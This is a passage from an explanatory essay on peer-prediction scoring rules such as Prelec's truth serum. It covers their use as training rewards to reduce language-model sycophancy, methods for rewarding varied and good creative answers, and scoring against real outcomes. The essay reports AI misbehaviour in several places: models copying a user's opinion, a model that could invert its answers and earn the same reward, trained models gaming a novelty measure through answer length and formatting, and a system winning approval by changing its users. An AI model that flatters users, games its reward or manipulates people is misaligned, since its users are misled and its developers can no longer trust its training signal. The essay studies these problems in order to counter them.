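Here *x*ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, *p*ⱼ is the person's prediction of that share, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *k*. The first term scores the person's answer, and the sum scores their prediction. The sum is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The weight α is often 1.

Suppose that 30% of people answer "woodcock" and everyone predicted 15%. Those who answered "woodcock" score ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2, or about 0.69. "Bird" was less common than predicted, at 70% against 85%, so those who gave it score ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. Everybody also loses 0.07 for the inaccurate prediction.

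The scheme works because people's opinions affect their predictions. Suppose raters are judging business pitches, and each pitch is equally likely to be one where half of them find a flaw or one where a tenth do. An accountant who finds a flaw should think it 83% likely that this is a pitch where half do, and so expect 43% of the others to find it. "Sound" would be the accountant's better answer if points were given for matching another rater, but "flawed" is better under Prelec's scheme. This is because raters who found nothing have less reason to expect others to find a flaw, so the average prediction is lower than the share the accountant expects. The table shows the average score for each answer in a large group where everyone else is honest.

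| What the rater found | Score for answering "flawed" | Score for answering "sound" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw | +0.20 | −0.19 |
| No flaw | −0.45 | +0.03 |

This result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must start with the same beliefs about how common each opinion is, update them by Bayes' rule and know that the others do too. People with different opinions must make different predictions. The group must also be large enough that one person's answer hardly changes the totals. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2025) points out that people in published datasets often start with very different beliefs.

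### Relabelled answers, shortcuts and shared mistakes

If all the raters agree to write "sound" when they mean "flawed" and vice versa, and swap their predictions to match, they earn exactly what honest raters would. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that no scheme in a large class can guarantee that the truth pays strictly more than a joint relabelling like this. They designed the Disagreement Mechanism, which pays individuals for agreeing and the group for disagreeing. Under it, honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except relabelling. They consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination, which seems right for strangers who can't talk to each other.

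Raters can coordinate much more easily on something they notice at a glance than on something that takes effort to judge. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade each other's essays. If all of them judge by length or formatting, their grades match even if nobody reads the essays. Gao and colleagues prove that when such cues exist, no scheme that only compares raters' reports with each other can guarantee that careful, honest grading earns the highest reward.

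Gao and colleagues recommend checking a few grades against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and paying a constant amount for the rest. Suppose reading a pitch carefully costs a rater a dollar's worth of effort and raises the chance of agreeing with a trusted accountant from 50% to 90%. With a $10 bonus for agreement, careful reading earns the rater an extra $4 on average when the accountant checks. The rater should therefore read carefully if the accountant checks more than a quarter of the pitches, whatever the other raters do. Gao and colleagues also prove that adding a payment for matching other raters increases the number of checks needed to make honest work the best-paid outcome for everyone. Their proof covers every applicable scheme they knew of.

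There is little evidence about how people respond to these schemes. Lehmann reviews more than 25 and concludes that he can't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. Many experiments on the Bayesian truth serum only told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula. That promise does work. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people making a real decision gave 44% of their earnings to charity, while people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77%. Those who were asked the hypothetical question but also told that honesty would pay said 47%. But this is evidence about trust in the experimenter, and the promise might have worked just as well with no formula behind it. Two experiments by Weaver and Prelec come closer to testing the formula, because participants saw their scores after each question and became more accurate over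 time.

Even if everyone answers honestly, a high-scoring answer may be incoherent. Suppose 30% of founders believe that a company losing money on every box will become profitable by growing, and people predicted that only 15% would. The mistaken founders each get ln 2 for their answer, as the birdwatchers did. Conversely, a good idea can go unrewarded if only one person has it. If one adviser in a hundred suggests collection points, the peer truth serum gives that adviser no reward, because nobody else's answer matches. Both schemes can reveal knowledge that several people share but hesitate to report. But neither includes a check of the reasoning behind an answer, so rewarding coherent, unexpected answers would require a separate check on quality.

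### A truth serum as a training reward

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used Prelec's formula to train language models. They gave a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion, and had it write 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored the responses as if each came from a different person, then made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The training didn't need correct answers or human ratings.

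Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group, a response that copies the user earns less on average than one that reports the model's own belief. The proof concerns rewards and doesn't guarantee that training will reduce sycophancy. It also allows a version of relabelling, since a model that always stated the opposite of its belief would earn as much as an honest one. They expect training to avoid this because models start out mostly honest, and mixing honest and inverted answers earns less than consistently giving either.

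In tests on 100 questions, SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, changed its answer in response to the user's opinion 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Of the four other small models, only Phi-3 became significantly less sycophantic on this test, and only with one of the two prompts. The researchers also used correct answers to choose which saved copy of Phi-3 to report.

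The peer truth serum worked about as well on SmolLM3, reducing sycophancy by 15 percentage points. Two versions of the robust Bayesian truth serum, which has stronger guarantees of honesty, produced no significant reduction. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers causes the improvement. But when they rewarded only the predictions, which gave the model no direct reason to change its answers, sycophancy still fell by 14 points. They suggest that the prompt may have contributed, because it told the model that it would earn more for an answer that was more common than expected.

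When correct answers are available, simpler training is more efficient. Fine-tuning on examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion cut the rate to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is more useful for questions without an answer key, but it was tested on one-word answers and would score a guess and a worked calculation the same if both ended in "false".

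### Training for variety and quality together

For stories, slogans and business ideas, researchers can reward answers more directly for being unusual and good. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Chung and colleagues' diversity-weighted version of direct preference optimisation, in which a pair of preferred and rejected answers counts for more if the preferred one is unlike the other answers to the same prompt. If a common slogan has a weight of 0.2 and an unusual one 0.8, a pair in which raters preferred the unusual slogan counts four times as much as one in which they preferred the common slogan. This method relies on the raters' preferences to judge quality. *Creative Preference Optimization* adds weights for novelty, surprise and quality.

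*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which answers go into the pairs, treating a rare, good answer as preferred and a common, poor one as rejected. The best version used 35.1% more distinct words than the Llama model it started from, and its quality was higher. Developers can set how good an answer must be to qualify, but a stricter standard leaves less variety.

These methods still reward particular answers, and Albalak and colleagues argue that this limits them. If training rewards a model for a surprising slogan, the model will use that slogan more often, and the slogan will stop being surprising. They call this the creative paradox. They instead train a second model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each request. The model that answers the request never changes. They reward a primer if it leads to answers that are good, different from the usual ones and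 different from each other.

For example, one request was to imagine being a time traveller and describe the first thing you notice. The primer suggested focusing on one object that shouldn't exist in that era, and the answering model described a carved obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

The researchers compared this with two methods that train the answering model itself. Diversified GRPO adapts the diversity-weighted approach, while DARLING uses a trained classifier to identify which answers are really different. They used each method to generate 64 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests.

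| Method | Average quality, out of 100 | Distinct answers, out of 64 | Distinct answers that passed both tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARLING, without a reward for departure | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| DARLING, with a reward for departure | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Diversified GRPO, with a reward for departure | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| Creative priming, with a reward for departure | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

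In DARLING's first row, which had no departure test, answers scored highest for quality but almost none were unusual. Diversified GRPO had a quality test, but it was too weak to stop answers from becoming noticeably worse as they became more varied. Giving it eight times as many practice answers per request lowered its average quality further, to 69.1. An untrained version of the priming model produced only 4.5 distinct answers that passed both tests, so the advantage came from training and not just from adding advice to the request. With the same primers, four commercial models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality.

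The two directly trained models became different partly by changing the form of their answers. Diversified GRPO tended to write very short answers, and DARLING wrote long, heavily formatted ones. Such answers can score as original on a measure of departure even if their ideas are ordinary.

AI models judged quality throughout Albalak and colleagues' comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the primed answers. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a model to mark passages in which it should write more freely, as a base model would. Human raters found its stories more creative than those of ordinary trained models 70.3% of the time. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead proposes combining further training on creative writing with a reward for variety across a group of stories.

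### Feedback after the consequences

The meal-kit plan will eventually have a result that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Lehmann argues that when the truth becomes known, it is better to score answers against it than against each other, because each person then does best by answering honestly, whatever the others report.

Suppose a chatbot estimates that the founder's company has a 20% chance of making a profit within a year. It tells the founder a probability *q*, and a year later it receives a reward of 1 − (*q* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the company made a profit and 0 if it didn't. Reporting its honest estimate of 20% earns 0.84 on average, while reporting an encouraging 90% earns 0.35.

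This score can also combine the two tests. If everyone expected a 70% chance of profit, that forecast would earn 0.59 on average. Subtracting that 0.59 from the chatbot's score leaves 0.25 for the honest forecast, −0.24 for the encouraging one and zero for repeating the expected 70%. A chatbot would gain only if its forecast differed from the expected one and was closer to the truth.

Lehmann notes that developers wouldn't need to follow up every case, since honesty is still the better strategy if there is some chance of a check. When an outcome would take too long to learn, developers may be able to use good forecasters' predictions in its place. Lehmann reviews a trial by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people, in which some participants earned more for predicting what a group of proven forecasters would say. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of people without such an incentive,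 and not significantly worse than those of people scored against real outcomes. Atanasov and colleagues found in 2025 that, for unlikely events, scoring people against a combined forecast worked about as well as scoring them against real outcomes.

Judging a chatbot's advice by results also has problems. If the founder drops the plan after a warning, nobody finds out whether the warning was right, so the data will contain only plans that went ahead. A good plan can also fail because a flood closes the kitchen. By the time the result is known, the company may have replaced the chatbot.

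Asking users for a rating some months later is easier than measuring consequences, but it doesn't measure the same thing. In the study of Claude conversations, ratings seemed to reflect harms that users had noticed, such as a message that went badly, but not false beliefs they still held. A delay alone wouldn't correct those beliefs. A late rating also gives a system more time to earn approval by changing the user, as the gossip feed did.

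### Asking people about a longer-term goal

Developers can also ask for an immediate judgment but change the question. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask chatbots to settle personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. They call a reply oracular if it gives the user an interpretation, a decision or a finished message. A less oracular reply offers information or questions that help the user decide. The researchers trained four small open models to give more of these less oracular replies, then had 198 people compare the trained models with the originals.

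Participants chose the less oracular reply 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53.1% of the time when asked which would help people "develop their own interpretation". The increase was statistically significant, but 53.1% was not distinguishable from an even split, so the second question weakened the preference for ready-made verdicts without clearly reversing it. The study didn't test which replies actually helped people think.

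The result still matters for training because ordinary preference data come from the first kind of question. A reward model also gave the lowest quality scores to the models that had become least oracular, so training on its scores would tend to undo the change. When Cheng and colleagues had commercial models guess what users wanted, the models chose a fast answer 47–58% of the time. But of 52 people who had just reviewed their own chat histories, only six leaned towards being told what to do, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance.

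People may ask a challenging chatbot for verdicts and decisions as readily as they ask a sycophantic one, so disagreement doesn't necessarily make them more independent. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the three-week experiment with sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. These requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one.

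A less oracular reply can also fail to be coherent divergence. If the founder asks whether to launch, a list of things to consider could leave out the $4 loss. A reply that states the loss and shows the subtraction is firm, but the founder can check it.

### Who decides what is coherent

All the training methods for variety rely on someone, often another AI model, to judge quality. The judge that Albalak and colleagues used scored answers partly for clarity and coherence, but also for surprise, so its quality score gave some credit for being unexpected. It gave high scores easily. When asked what a time traveller notices first, DARLING's model produced a long, formatted discussion that included salmon migration and cost estimates. The judge gave it 98 out of 100, the same score as the ordinary model's flowing description.

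Typicality bias could lead human judges to mark down a sound idea because it is unfamiliar, so the quality test would cancel part of the reward for an unexpected answer. Judges may also reward confident writing. They would probably do better checking particular steps than giving an overall impression. Software can verify that $30 minus $34 is a loss, and a courier can say whether collection points would really cut packing and delivery from $15 a box to $8.

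This is harder for questions of value. No calculation settles whether the founder should risk the family's savings, and two people can reason consistently from different priorities to opposite answers. A company that scored the conclusion would be deciding which opinions count as sensible for all its users. It could instead score whether the reasons support the conclusion and whether the reply includes what would change that conclusion, though it would still be choosing what counts as a good reason.

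### Learning to perform dissent

If a system rewarded people for unexpected answers, they would probably learn to supply them, just as job applicants described themselves as more analytical for an AI assessor. A founder might start every pitch with "Everyone in this industry is wrong" because the phrase raised the score. If a thousand founders did the same, their pitches would be as alike as before, because they would be conforming to an expectation of dissent.

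Jo and Raghavan's bonus for originality made people's camera pitches more varied but somewhat lowered their technical quality. The bonus applied to only one task, so the experiments can't show whether people would settle on a standard way of seeming original after months of practice. The directly trained models gave short, heavily formatted answers, which suggests that a learning system can settle on one quickly.

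Updating the predictions after each round would reduce the reward for a standard form of dissent. In the peer truth serum, the reward for a rare word falls as more people use it. A program that scored pitches could likewise add each week's entries to its record, and "Everyone in this industry is wrong" would soon count as the expected opening. People might just move on to the next fashionable objection, so the scoring would still have to rely mainly on the quality test.

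One way to recognise a performed objection is to change the facts and ask again. Suppose an employee objects that more subscribers will mean a bigger loss, and a researcher then says that packing and delivery now cost $6 a box instead of $15. The company would now earn $5 on each box, so an employee who had understood the arithmetic would withdraw the objection, while one who had only learned that objections score well would have no reason to.
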